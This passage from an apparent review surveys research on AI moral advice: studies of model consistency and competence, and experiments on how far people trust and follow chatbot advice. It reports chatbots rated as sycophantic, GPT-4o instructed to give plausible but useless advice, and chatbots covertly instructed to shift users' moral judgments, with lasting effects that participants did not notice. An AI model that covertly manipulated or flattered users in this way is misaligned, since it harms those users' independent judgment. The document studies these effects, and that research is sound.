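Training might make a model's moral judgments more consistent. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Google model, Gemma-4 4B, to argue better about moral dilemmas. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic solver to check that no course of action could satisfy both duties in any of them. The model wrote eight competing arguments for each prompt, compared them in pairs, and learned to write more like the winners. It compared each pair in both orders, and if its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.

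The model was more consistent after training. When the researchers swapped the order of the options in ambiguous dilemmas, its verdict changed in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%. It was also more decisive, giving indirect answers to 6.2% of advice posts, down from 25.5%. But it chose the right moral for a fable from five options 53.4% of the time, down from 56.5%. It accepted the user's framing of a problem in 7.5% of advice posts, up from 5.2%, and sided with the narrator about as often as before.

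The training method helps explain this. It rewarded the model for arguments that the model itself rated highly, and the reward favoured words such as "must" and "should". The training gave the model no information about whether a verdict was right. Halving the order flips raises the maximum possible accuracy from about 93% to 97%, by the calculation used above, but a model can still score well below that if it keeps giving the same wrong verdicts.

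The experiment involved one small model, and matching a fable to its moral is partly a test of reading comprehension, so the 3.1-point fall is weak evidence that the training harmed moral judgment. It is better evidence that consistency can improve a lot without any gain in accuracy, so users can't assume that a decisive answer is reliable.

### Kidneys and indecision

Kidney allocation allows a closer comparison with people, because researchers have collected many human choices. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, on some of the patient pairs from Boerstler and colleagues' research on stability. When one patient was better on every count, the models chose that patient, as nearly everyone does. On several of the controversial pairs, most models favoured the patient whom most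 people had not chosen. The models gave more weight than people did to years of life gained, and less to time on the waiting list.

Some models also based their choices on a single fact. When patients differed in age, drinking and health, both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient. People generally preferred younger patients too, but might choose an older one if the younger one drank heavily and had a history of cancer.

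In a simpler set of 14 pairs, 17.3% of human responses were for the less popular patient, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% of model responses, depending on the model. The models' consistency isn't necessarily a fault, since a model that always gave the right answer would never vary, and the human responses came from many people with different values. But someone who sees one firm recommendation can't tell that many people would have chosen differently.

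The researchers let the models choose to flip a coin, in case they had lacked a way to express doubt. People chose the coin flip fairly often, but the models very rarely did, although Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more than the others. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference.

Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. The best, Qwen-3-14B, improved from predicting 58.0% of people's choices to 76.7%. When the training data included coin flips, the models learned to flip coins too, but over 60% of their flips were on choices where the person had been decisive, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin. Training can therefore make a model express indecision more often without making that indecision a useful warning.

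### Right verdicts and moral competence

A model can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. For example, a chatbot might excuse a broken promise whenever the user mentions a job interview. That may be right if the user had promised to help a friend move house, but the chatbot would also excuse someone who had promised to drive a friend to hospital. Moral competence means giving appropriate answers because of the considerations that make them appropriate, so that the answers change when those considerations do.

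Machidon and colleagues had people and models choose from ten moral principles to explain why they judged an everyday action wrong. They measured the overlap between two judges as the number of principles both chose divided by the number either chose. Overlap averaged 0.69 among the three leading models, 0.42 among people, and 0.35 between people and models. The models' reasons were closer to one another's than to people's, but people also differed a good deal among themselves. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict.

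Competence also includes noticing which facts matter. Snoswell and colleagues found that almost all the evaluations they reviewed used scenarios in which the writer had already picked out the morally relevant facts. Only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information. Real users may bury an important fact among trivial ones or leave it out. For example, a user asking about a friend who is moving house might not mention that the friend has a bad back.

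In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested how much this preparation helps. They asked six models and some lay people to identify the morally relevant features of a scenario, weigh them, give reasons, reach a conclusion and say what else they would need to know. Other lay people then compared the responses in pairs. On 12 scenarios from published research, no model did significantly worse than the lay people on any of the five skills, and GPT-4o did better on four.

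The researchers then wrote 12 new scenarios with irrelevant details and without morally loaded language. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash now did worse than lay people at identifying what mattered. The gap was modest. Claude scored −0.35 on a log-odds scale, which means an assessor would have about a 41% chance of preferring its response to the human one.

The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the models, because the researchers used the best of several human responses to each scenario. Style may also have influenced the assessors' ratings. They rated professional philosophers no higher than lay people, which could mean that philosophers are no better at this task, or that they are better and the assessors couldn't tell.

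*MOREBENCH* (2025) relies on experts instead. Fifty-three people with training or experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas. Each criterion has a weight from −3 for a serious flaw to +3 for something essential, and another AI model checks which criteria a piece of reasoning meets. Strong expert essays arguing for opposite conclusions received similar scores (0.53 and 0.55), so the criteria do not seem to favour one verdict.

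Fourteen models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, met an average of 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 47.9% of those about weighing considerations against one another. Their scores had almost no relationship to their results in mathematics and coding, so success in those fields is a poor guide to a model's moral reasoning. The scores need some caution because the graders used the models' intermediate reasoning, and longer reasoning has more chances to meet a criterion. For some commercial models, only a summary of that reasoning was available.

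A more basic requirement is that a model's priorities be consistent. If it judges physical harm worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty worse than disrespect for authority, it should judge physical harm worse than disrespect for authority. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok, on 12 sets of such comparisons each. In 36 of the 60 sets, a model's choices fitted a single ranking, but in only 8 did it judge the higher-ranked wrong to be worse at least 90% of the time on every pair. GPT-5.2 accounted for 6 of those 8. Swapping the order in which the two wrongs appeared changed the results in 26 of 30 comparisons.

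Averaging all the answers hid this instability. In the averages, four of the five models appeared to share nearly the same sensible ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, that average ranking did not match the ranking in any individual set. The models had to answer immediately, so extended reasoning might improve the result. But the finding casts doubt on claims about a model's "values" that rest only on averages over many questions.

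### Which cases look dependable

In Madur's comparison, all five models gave the same verdict on 79 of the 100 scenarios without extended reasoning. On the other 21, agreement was close to chance, with an average of 5.4 of the 10 possible pairs of models agreeing on each scenario. A four-to-one split produces six agreeing pairs and a three-to-two split produces four, so about 70% of the disputed scenarios must have split four to one.

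If each scenario has one right answer, the models' average accuracy on the disputed ones ranges from 26%, if the majority is always wrong, to 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 60% = 74%, if it is always right. Extended reasoning raised the average number of agreeing pairs to 6.7, but the sample was too small to be confident that the improvement was real.

In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiments, changing the post flipped 8.9% of verdicts that the other party was at fault, compared with 54.0% of verdicts that no one was. Verdicts were also more likely to flip on posts where a model gave varying answers to the same text. A user could therefore check a verdict by asking the same question several times, in different words, or by asking a second model. Conflicting answers are a good reason for doubt, but agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy because the models may share the same mistakes.

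Current evidence best supports relying on these models in short, clear cases, such as when one person has plainly behaved badly or one option is better in every relevant way. It supports relying on them much less when several people share the blame or nobody deserves it, when good considerations conflict, or when important facts are missing or hard to spot. The promise to help a friend move house is one of these harder cases, because nobody has behaved badly, the person has good reasons both to help the friend and to go to the interview, and the answer may depend on something the person hasn't thought to mention.

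## Surveys and blind ratings of AI moral advice

Few people who ask a chatbot about a promise will have seen test results like these, so their trust in its advice must rest on something else. Researchers have studied that trust mainly through surveys and blind ratings. In surveys, they describe an advisor as an AI and ask people how much they trust it. In blind ratings, people judge the quality of advice without knowing who wrote it. People in most surveys say they trust AI less than humans, but in blind ratings they like AI advice at least as much as human advice.

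### Trust in an advisor described as AI

*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four preregistered studies with 2,604 people in the UK. In the first study, 1,008 participants read dilemmas with advice from either human experts or AI systems. In one dilemma, people are hiding in a cellar from enemy soldiers, and someone must decide whether to smother a crying baby so the soldiers don't find them.

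Some of the advice was utilitarian, meaning it recommended whatever would have the best consequences overall. The rest was deontological, meaning it treated some duties, such as the duty not to kill, as binding even when breaking them would do more good. The wording was the same whether the advisor was a human or an AI.

Participants trusted the AI advisors less, were less willing to trust them on other issues, and said they would blame someone more for following an AI's advice. A second study with 1,030 people had the same results. Participants still tended to rate the AI advisors above the midpoint of the trust scale.

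People trusted the AI less than a human who gave identical advice, which Myers and Everett call algorithm aversion. The lower trust may still have been justified, because two advisors who agree on one dilemma can differ greatly in how reliable they are on others. Participants seemed to be considering future dilemmas too. When they agreed with a human advisor, they expected to agree again, but agreeing with an AI advisor did not have this effect.

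### The penalty for utilitarian advice

Participants were also wary of advisors who recommended killing one person to save others. Much of this wariness came from disagreement with the advice. When the death was a side effect of saving people, as when someone diverts poisonous gas into a room with one person in it, 70% of participants favoured the sacrifice, and participants trusted utilitarian advisors more. When the death was the means of saving people, as with the baby, only 42% favoured it, and participants trusted utilitarian advisors less. After allowing for each participant's own opinion, Myers and Everett still found lower trust in utilitarian advisors in both kinds of case.

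The second study added dilemmas about whether to help strangers or people close to home. In one, an engineer has planned to spend a week building houses for a charity, but her mother is lonely and housebound after an operation. Two-thirds of participants gave the deontological answer to these dilemmas. Once the researchers accounted for this, participants did not penalize advisors further for being utilitarian.

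The penalty applied to human advisors too, although the University of Kent's summary of the research, *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, presents it mainly as a problem for AI. In the second study's dilemmas about killing, the penalty was larger for human advisors than for AI advisors once the researchers accounted for agreement. One possible reason is that people expect AI to be utilitarian. Participants were more surprised when an AI gave deontological advice than when a human did. The tests of language models described earlier only partly support this expectation, since most models reacted more strongly to consequences than people did, but many also favoured doing nothing.

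In the last study, 377 people compared four unlabelled advisors on a dilemma. An armed man tells an employee named James to kill a random colleague, or a bomb will kill the other five. Asked whether he should do it, one advisor always said no and another always said yes. A third said no but switched to yes when the bomb threatened about 1,000 people, and a fourth switched when the employee was named Julie instead of James. Participants agreed about equally with the advisor who always said no and the one who responded to the number of lives, yet they trusted the first more, so something other than agreement explains the difference in trust. They may have valued predictability, which is useful in an advisor but, as the earlier tests showed, doesn't make its answers right.

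### Distrust and persuasion across countries

*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) summarises a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, which extends these findings beyond the UK. People generally trusted human moral advisors more than AI, particularly when the advice was utilitarian. They still tended to move their judgments towards the AI's advice, especially when it was deontological. Landes and colleagues similarly found that, in everyday dilemmas, participants rated human advisors as more trustworthy but AI advice as just as persuasive.

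Predicting reliance from the trust ratings would therefore underestimate how much the AI influenced people. Whether that influence was a problem depends on how good the advice was, which trust ratings don't measure.

### Blind ratings of explanations and advice

The results differ when people aren't told that an AI wrote the advice. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, showed US adults ten pairs of short explanations of why an action was or wasn't wrong. In each pair, GPT-4, released in March 2023, had written one explanation and a student in an introductory philosophy course had written the other. The researchers analysed responses from 286 of the 299 people who completed the survey. Only seven guessed, before being told, that an AI had written some of the explanations.

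Participants could choose either explanation or neither on each of ten qualities. On average, they chose GPT-4's explanation as the one they agreed with more in about two more pairs than the student's. GPT-4 led by about three pairs on intelligence and one and a half on trustworthiness, but had no lead on compassion. These advantages are moderate, although the researchers had picked the best answers from a pool of 68 students.

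Participants then learned that one explanation in each pair came from a chatbot. Near the end of the survey, they rated their willingness to seek moral advice from an AI at 2.4 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5. They had just rated an AI's moral explanations above a human's, so never having seen good moral explanations from an AI can't be the only reason for their low willingness.

However, explaining a verdict is easier than advising on a hard choice. The actions included robbing someone at gunpoint and wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, and most people can judge both without advice. GPT-4's explanations were also about 25% longer on average. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a published reply to the research, attributes the ratings to style.

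Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) used harder questions and a more experienced human adviser, comparing GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. According to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, 900 people recruited online rated GPT-4o's advice as "more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct" than Appiah's. Some of the columns may have appeared before GPT-4o's training data ended, so the model could have learned from the published answers.

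In that list, "correct" reflects only the raters' opinion. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that a quick reader might have trouble accepting an answer Appiah had considered at length. He also said it would be wrong to assume the crowd's average judgment was more reliable than Appiah's.

### GPT-4 and The Ethicist

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, also compared AI advice with Appiah's, and tested the effect of telling people which was which. They used 20 dilemmas that The Ethicist had published after GPT-4's release, so the model could not have seen the answers. They also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example, to make the writing styles more alike.

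In a 2023 pilot, some participants rated the usefulness of single pieces of advice without knowing the source, and gave GPT-4 and Appiah similar scores. Others saw both answers to a dilemma and chose the more useful one, picking GPT-4's 57% of the time. That lead came mostly from people recruited online, who chose GPT-4's answer 59.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for business students at an elite university.

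The main experiment randomly assigned 642 people to three groups, each of whom considered five of the dilemmas.

| What participants saw | What they chose | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the dilemma (219 people) | Whose advice they would prefer to receive | 72.6% | 27.4% |
| Both answers, with sources shown (211 people) | Which answer was more useful | 53.2% | 46.8% |
| Both answers, with sources hidden (212 people) | Which answer was more useful | 46.3% | 53.7% |

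Meincke and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion falling from 72.6% to 53.2% and then to 46.3%. The last figure can't measure aversion to AI because those participants didn't know which answer came from the AI, so it is better treated as a baseline. The human's share was 6.9 percentage points higher when participants saw the sources, and because the answers were identical, the labels must have caused the difference.

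The 19.4-point drop between the first two groups is harder to interpret, because the two groups were also asked different questions. Someone could find the AI's answer more useful and still prefer to ask a human, perhaps because they want advice from someone who has had similar troubles. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that the change of wording may explain part of the drop. Each person was in only one group, so the drop doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

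In *A moral Turing test*, participants read justifications for moral choices, guessed whether a human or an AI had written each one, and said whether they agreed with it. They agreed less with the ones they believed came from an AI, whoever had written them. People could be marking down AI writing, or they could suspect an AI when they read something they dislike. Meincke and colleagues assigned labels at random instead of having people guess, so the 6.9-point difference in their experiment must come from people marking down the AI.

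### People who have talked to an AI advisor

The preference for humans may weaken or reverse after a real conversation. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants discussed a donation with a chatbot or another person before deciding what to give, while a third group received no advice. Participants judged the chatbots more trustworthy, rational and convincing than the human advisors, but also more sycophantic. Donations did not differ across the three groups.

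The chatbots shared more facts, stated an opinion more often and gave more justification for their recommendations. The trust ratings may therefore reflect how engaged each advisor was as well as how good its advice was. Cheung's results are also the opposite of the 12-country pattern, in which people trusted the AI less but moved towards its advice.

Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users* reports polling by the Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, in which more than half of the adults who had used AI for personal or relationship advice found it more helpful than their friends or family. People who expect bad advice from AI presumably don't ask for it, so this result probably overstates how positive the wider public would be. The question also covered personal advice in general, much of which isn't moral.

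### Whether good advice justifies trust

Meincke and colleagues have a reasonable case that reading good advice is a fair basis for trusting it. A forecasting algorithm may produce only a number, but a language model's advice comes with reasons in ordinary language, which a reader can examine before deciding whether to act. Philosophers who worry about moral deference recommend something close to this. A sceptic who becomes less sceptical after reading a sound argument is responding to evidence.

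Participants responded to the content of the advice to some extent. On four of the 20 dilemmas, including one about moving unattended beach gear, people who had read the advice chose the AI less often than people who had not yet read any. Appiah gave clear instructions on these dilemmas, while GPT-4's advice was more abstract.

Because ordinary readers might miss subtle flaws, the researchers also recruited four pastors, a rabbi and 13 academics with expertise in ethics. Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, that this group was "probably the gold standard" and that they thought highly of the AI's answers. The experts didn't know which answers came from the AI, so prejudice for or against AI can't explain their ratings.

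But the panel was very small. Seventeen of the 18 experts responded, and only 11 of them chose between the two answers. They preferred GPT-4 55.5% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of about 34% to 75% when converted to percentages, so experts could prefer Appiah two to one or GPT-4 three to one. This is some evidence that GPT-4's advice wasn't obviously bad, but it doesn't establish that the two were equally good.

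The experts were also judging usefulness, which isn't the same as correctness. Advice about the broken promise could be clear, kind and practical, and still overlook the friend's bad back. Omissions like this are much harder for a reader to notice than weak arguments.

Even a small preference for the AI's writing style could account for the blind results. If people picked GPT-4 for its smooth writing in 14% of choices and picked the better advice in the rest, it would win 57% of the time even if its advice were better only half the time (14% plus half of the remaining 86%). If style decided 30% of choices, GPT-4 could win 57% while giving the better advice in only about 39% of cases. Matching the styles probably reduced this effect, but Meincke and colleagues accept that their participants judged the substance and the writing together. Terwiesch told Knowledge at Wharton that Appiah, in an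 email exchange, attributed the AI's success to its persuasiveness and to its having found a "cultural average". If so, high ratings, like majority verdicts, don't reveal mistakes that most people make.

The experiment also had no group that read bad advice. Even if people become more willing to accept an AI after reading good advice, we don't know whether bad advice would make them less willing, or by how much. The results therefore show that people's trust in AI moral advice can change, but not that the trust is warranted.

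Even if a reader could recognise right answers perfectly, a handful of them would be weak evidence that an AI is reliable. If its errors are independent, an AI that is right 90% of the time has a 59% chance of getting five dilemmas all right, and one that is right only 70% of the time still has a 17% chance. Five right answers should raise the reader's trust, but they can't rule out an AI that is wrong in three cases out of ten.

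## Experiments on whether people follow bad moral advice

Trust ratings don't show whether people follow an advisor's advice, or whether they follow it less when it is bad, so researchers give people moral advice and measure how their judgments change. They still have to decide which advice is bad. One solution is to assign the advice at random, so that half the participants hear that an act is acceptable and half hear that it isn't. These answers can't both be right, so if people follow both equally readily, some must be following bad advice. Another solution is to make the advisor or its reasons so poor that nobody would defend them.

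### A friend, a stranger and an algorithm

*Zombies in the Loop?* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2022) reports three online experiments in which participants received randomly chosen advice. The analysis covered 1,593 US residents who had passed a comprehension check. Each participant imagined choosing between a friend and a stranger. In one scenario, a recruiter had one vacancy and thought the stranger was the better candidate. In another, a prosecutor had to decide which of two suspicious financial firms to raid, one of them run by a friend. In the third, a health official had one place to give on a waiting list for donated kidneys.

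An advisor then said that favouring the friend was either ethically acceptable or unacceptable. Participants used a slider to show which way they leaned, from 0 for the friend to 100 for the stranger. The researchers counted anything below 50 as a decision for the friend.

The experiments differed in how they described the advisor. In the first, the advisor was either an impartial human or an algorithm that imitated the judgments of impartial humans. In the second, participants read that nobody knew what the algorithm's advice was based on. In the third, the human advisor was a convicted criminal, and the algorithm imitated convicted criminals.

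| Advisor | Shift caused by the advice (points out of 100) | Chose the friend after "unacceptable" | Chose the friend after "acceptable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial human | 16.0 | 23% | 43% |
| Algorithm imitating impartial humans | 12.8 | 20% | 34% |
| Algorithm with an unknown basis | 11.0 | 21% | 32% |
| Algorithm imitating convicted criminals | 17.5 | 15% | 36% |
| Convicted criminal | 1.6 | 28% | 27% |

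Participants ignored the human convict, whose advice produced a shift of 1.6 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. But they followed the algorithm that imitated convicts about as much as they followed an impartial human. Each shift has a margin of error of about seven points, so the order of the top four rows means little. The margins are still narrow enough to rule out that participants followed an algorithm much less because it was trained on bad data. The algorithm that imitated convicts could have had at most about five points less influence than the one that imitated impartial people, and up to 14 points more.

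Krügel and colleagues accept that a criminal may know what is right and do something else. Following a convict's advice on whether to hire a friend therefore isn't obviously a mistake. But participants disregarded the advice when it came from a human convict, presumably because they thought convicts were poor advisors. If that is a good reason to ignore the person, it should also count against a program that copies such people.

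The comparison between the algorithm and human-convict conditions is not fully randomised, because the researchers ran the human-convict conditions later. The later groups were 60% to 67% male, compared with 35% to 46% for the earlier ones. Most of the difference in influence remained after the researchers adjusted for sex, age and attitudes to AI, but the groups may have differed in other ways.

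A more serious limit is that participants only read about the algorithm and never used it. They saw a few lines of description and one sentence of advice, then made a hypothetical choice about a job or a kidney. Someone who reads briefly that a program imitates criminals might not give this much thought. Krügel and colleagues suggest that participants wanted relief from a hard choice and so assumed that the algorithm was sound. A housing official who works with a score every day has more reason to ask where it comes from, but also more reason to want the decision made easier.

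About three-quarters of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice, while more than half thought most other participants would not have. Krügel and colleagues take this as a sign of self-deception, but the figures don't establish that. Switching the algorithm's advice changed the share choosing the friend by only 11 to 21 percentage points, and 21% to 26% of people admitted the advice had influenced them.

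### Contradictory answers from ChatGPT

*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) reports a later experiment that used advice from a real system and tested people's self-knowledge better. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, the researchers asked it several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. The answers varied with the wording of the question, and the researchers kept three in favour and three against. Participants read one of these answers, attributed either to ChatGPT or to a human moral advisor, and then judged one of the two trolley cases, either diverting the trolley with a switch or pushing a stranger off a bridge to stop it.

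The advice changed judgments in both cases, whichever source participants saw. In the bridge case, where most people usually oppose pushing the stranger, the advice determined which side the majority took. The researchers describe the effect as almost the same for both sources. That description fits the switch case well, but in the bridge case the human's advice seemed to have more influence, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.054).

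Eighty per cent of participants said they would have made the same judgment without advice. The researchers used these replies to work out what each person thought they would have decided alone. These imagined judgments still differed between the groups that read opposite answers, in the direction of the advice. They would have been similar if people had correctly allowed for the advice, so people had apparently adopted the view they read and come to regard it as their own.

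The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. The researchers recruited 1,851 people but, as planned, analysed only the 767 who could correctly identify both the advice and its source. People may remember advice better when it has persuaded them, in which case excluding the others would exaggerate its influence. But people who ask a chatbot for moral advice will usually notice the answer, so the 767 may resemble real users more closely than the full sample does.

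*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two follow-up studies with 1,925 people. ChatGPT's advice again influenced decisions about as much as an expert's, although some decisions hardly changed, particularly those based on negative emotions. People with a strong fear of making the wrong decision were more likely to follow advice from either source. Trust in AI was unrelated to how much people followed its advice, which is another reason not to use trust questionnaires to predict reliance on moral advice.

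None of the experiments by Krügel and colleagues described so far included a group that received no advice, so they can show that two pieces of advice led to different judgments, but not how much each contributed. *What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026), a dissertation reporting four studies, compared advice with a control condition in nine dilemmas about sacrificing someone. Advice to respect a moral rule made people more likely to do so, while advice to bring about the best overall outcome had little effect. This is hard to reconcile with the bridge result, where advice to push the stranger seems to have persuaded many people. Like Krügel and colleagues, Wolff found that human and AI advice were about equally influential, including in 20 everyday dilemmas.

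### An advisor with a terrible record

In all these experiments, participants knew about the advisor only from a label or description. Landes and colleagues gave people direct experience of a good or bad advisor, but their first experiment varied only the label. 189 people in the UK read advice on six everyday conflicts. In one conflict, someone has agreed to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds it would sell for $300 online. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but half the participants believed it came from a philosopher.

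Participants who read advice to act selfishly gave answers about 13 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than those who read advice to act generously. The label made no detectable difference. On average, participants rated the quality of the selfish advice at 39 and the generous advice at 79. Every group received advice, so we can't tell how much the selfish advice alone changed people's answers.

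In the second experiment, 490 people first judged either the laptop dilemma or a similar one about a used car, along with five filler dilemmas, before receiving any advice. They then tried "AdviceAI", which they believed was an experimental system that the researchers wanted help fine-tuning. It was really GPT-4o, instructed to give either very useful advice or advice that "looks useful but is actually not useful at all".

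Each participant asked AdviceAI two questions of their own. One asked how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share, and the bad version recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. Participants rated the good version's advice at 38.0 and the bad version's at −33.4 on a scale from −50 to 50. They then read AdviceAI's advice on one of the filler dilemmas, and finally on the dilemma they had judged at the start. The last piece of advice came from the first experiment and was equally sensible in both groups.

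The published statistical model gives the average changes in judgment. Positive numbers are moves towards the generous option.

| AdviceAI's earlier answers | Change after generous advice | Change after selfish advice | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | +6.2 | −17.6 | 23.8 |
| Absurd | +11.5 | −17.6 | 29.1 |

The bad record did not detectably reduce the influence of the final advice. The gap was 5.3 points wider for the absurd advisor, but that difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 points narrower to about 15 points wider, so the bad record may have reduced the advisor's influence slightly, but not by a large amount. If the absurd answers had halved that influence, the gap would have been about 12 points.

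Calibrated users should give much less weight to a recommendation without reasons when it comes from a less reliable advisor. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that selling to the uncle is right, and an advisor recommends selling online. If the advisor is right 70% of the time on such questions, the odds should fall from 60:40 to (60 × 30):(40 × 70), which is a 39% chance. If the advisor is right only half the time, the chance should stay at 60%.

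But the final advice also contained arguments, and someone who judged them on their merits would respond the same way in both groups, regardless of the source's record. The experiment therefore shows that a bad record barely reduces the influence of sensible-looking advice, not that people will follow bad advice.

Participants may also have changed their minds about the advisor by the time they answered. After the final advice, they rated the bad version's quality at 0.6 on average and the good version's at 30.5. More than half of the original difference in ratings had disappeared, apparently because of one or two more answers from the advisor. Some participants may have thought the system had begun to work properly, which would be reasonable if they believed the researchers were still adjusting it.

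Even so, participants rated the bad version 30 points lower than the good one without being detectably less influenced by it. They also trusted the good version more and said they would be more willing to follow it. In Lee and See's terms, their trust had good resolution because it distinguished a better advisor from a worse one, but their reliance did not. Most real users would find it much harder to tell the two apart, because they never see a chatbot give advice as obviously bad as recommending interpretive dance, and they rarely learn whether its moral advice was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) suggests that people adjust to an assistant's reliability only when they learn the correct answers.

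### Advice without reasons

If an advisor's record hardly matters, people might be persuaded by its arguments. In a third experiment, with 663 people, Landes and colleagues tested this by keeping the good version of AdviceAI and varying the reasons it gave for its final, selfish recommendation. One group read the same advice as before, which mentioned, for instance, what an extra $100 could pay for. A second read the recommendation without reasons, plus a neutral summary of the dilemma to match the length. A third read nonsensical reasons, including that laptops are known to become sentient and that fortune-telling squirrels favour the higher price.

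The recommendation without reasons moved people 6.9 points towards the selfish option, and adding good reasons did not make it significantly more persuasive. The version with absurd reasons moved people 6.9 points away from it. Landes and colleagues had not predicted this reversal when they registered the experiment, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The evidence that absurd reasons made the advice less persuasive is stronger than the evidence that they made it backfire.

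Landes and colleagues conclude that people use a "seems good enough" rule, checking advice for obvious faults and, if they find none, deferring to it without weighing the arguments. However, participants who read good reasons were more likely to say that the reasons had made them rethink their answer, although their answers had not changed more than other participants' by any reliable measure.

The finding that good reasons add nothing is uncertain. The averages in the paper imply that the recommendation with reasons moved people by about 10 points, 3 more than the bare recommendation. Allowing for sampling error, the true advantage could be anywhere from about −1 to 7 points. A 7-point advantage would mean that giving reasons doubles the effect of a recommendation.

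The "good" reasons weren't especially good either. They came from a set of selfish advice that participants in the first experiment had rated at 39 out of 100. The summary in the bare version also mentioned that the laptop could sell for $300 online, the main reason to break the agreement. Many readers would have thought of the extra money themselves, so a paragraph about it told them little new. Reasons might matter more when they point out something the reader has overlooked, such as the friend's bad back in the example of the broken promise.

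Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl independently reached a similar result in *Justification optional* (2026), a preregistered experiment with 1,269 people. Participants read advice, with or without a short justification, and then judged one dilemma about sacrificing someone. They accepted the advice as readily without a justification as with one. This was true whether they thought the advice came from ChatGPT or from a human moral advisor, so the result isn't specific to AI advice.

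### Advice as a way out

*Justification optional* proposes that advice offers people an easy escape from a dilemma. Someone choosing between two bad options may welcome any recommendation, because following it ends the discomfort of choosing. On this view, people would follow a friend's or a priest's advice for the same reason, but chatbots make the problem worse because they will advise on almost anything at any hour. The paper therefore recommends teaching people about ethics as well as how AI works.

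This would explain why the source and the reasons matter so little. It also fits Ikeda's finding that people who fear making the wrong decision follow advice more, whoever gives it. But if people wanted only a way out, they should have followed a convicted criminal's opinion as readily as anyone else's, yet participants ignored it. Absurd reasons also should not have made them less likely to follow the advice. People seem to need advice that at least appears respectable, as an ordinary chatbot answer does.

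The escape theory also predicts that advice should matter less once someone has made a decision. Yet participants in the second and third experiments by Landes and colleagues had already given an answer, and many changed it. Wolff tested this directly by asking people to decide, giving them human or AI advice, and asking them to decide again. People were much less likely to keep their first decision when the advice opposed it, and those who found the advice helpful were more likely to switch. They already had an answer and no longer needed an advisor to supply one, though some may still have felt uneasy about their first choice.

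A check for obvious faults would catch the squirrels, but not a fluent answer that leaves out an important fact. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) adapted a classic experiment in which the psychologist Solomon Asch had groups of people give plainly wrong answers to see whether a participant would go along. In the new version, 165 people judged moral dilemmas after seeing answers that contradicted generally accepted norms but were not nonsensical. An AI that explained its answers influenced them about as much as a human majority did.

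### Conversations and real money

People who use chatbots can also argue back, which might make them more careful or give the chatbot more chances to persuade them. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios and then discussed eight of them with chatbots. In four conversations, the chatbot had instructions to make the person's judgment stricter or more lenient, and in the other four, a control chatbot did not try to change it.

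Judgments moved in the intended direction after the persuasive conversations and didn't change after the others. The effects were large, 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations, and had grown to 1.0 to 2.1 by a follow-up two weeks later. Participants did not realise that one chatbot was trying to influence them, and they rated the two equally likable and convincing.

The sample was small, and the effect of a short conversation doesn't usually grow. Landes and colleagues, for instance, thought the changes they observed might be short-lived. People who came to judge an act more harshly or leniently still did not change how much punishment they thought it deserved.

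In Cheung's donation experiment, neither human nor AI advice changed how much people gave, which is the clearest evidence against a strong influence on behaviour. Participants were sharing a £97 lottery prize with a charity, so they had more at stake than people who only mark an answer on a slider. People may be easier to persuade when agreeing costs them nothing. The advice may also have made some people more generous and others less so, leaving the average unchanged. Krügel and colleagues' experiments avoid that problem by controlling the direction of the advice, but their participants had no money to lose.

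### Choosing which advisor to ask

Outside experiments, people usually choose their advisors, and a good choice could protect them from bad advice. Park and colleagues' study of 121 people, cited earlier on willingness to delegate, also examined what people look for in an AI advisor. Participants completed a 21-item questionnaire about their values. The researchers used the answers to work out which option each person's values favoured in eight two-option dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a work presentation.

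For each dilemma, participants compared three advisors and picked the one they would ask about a similar decision. For someone who values caring for friends above achievement, the advisors would respond like this:

| Advisor's recommendation and reason | Matches the person's values in | Share of choices |
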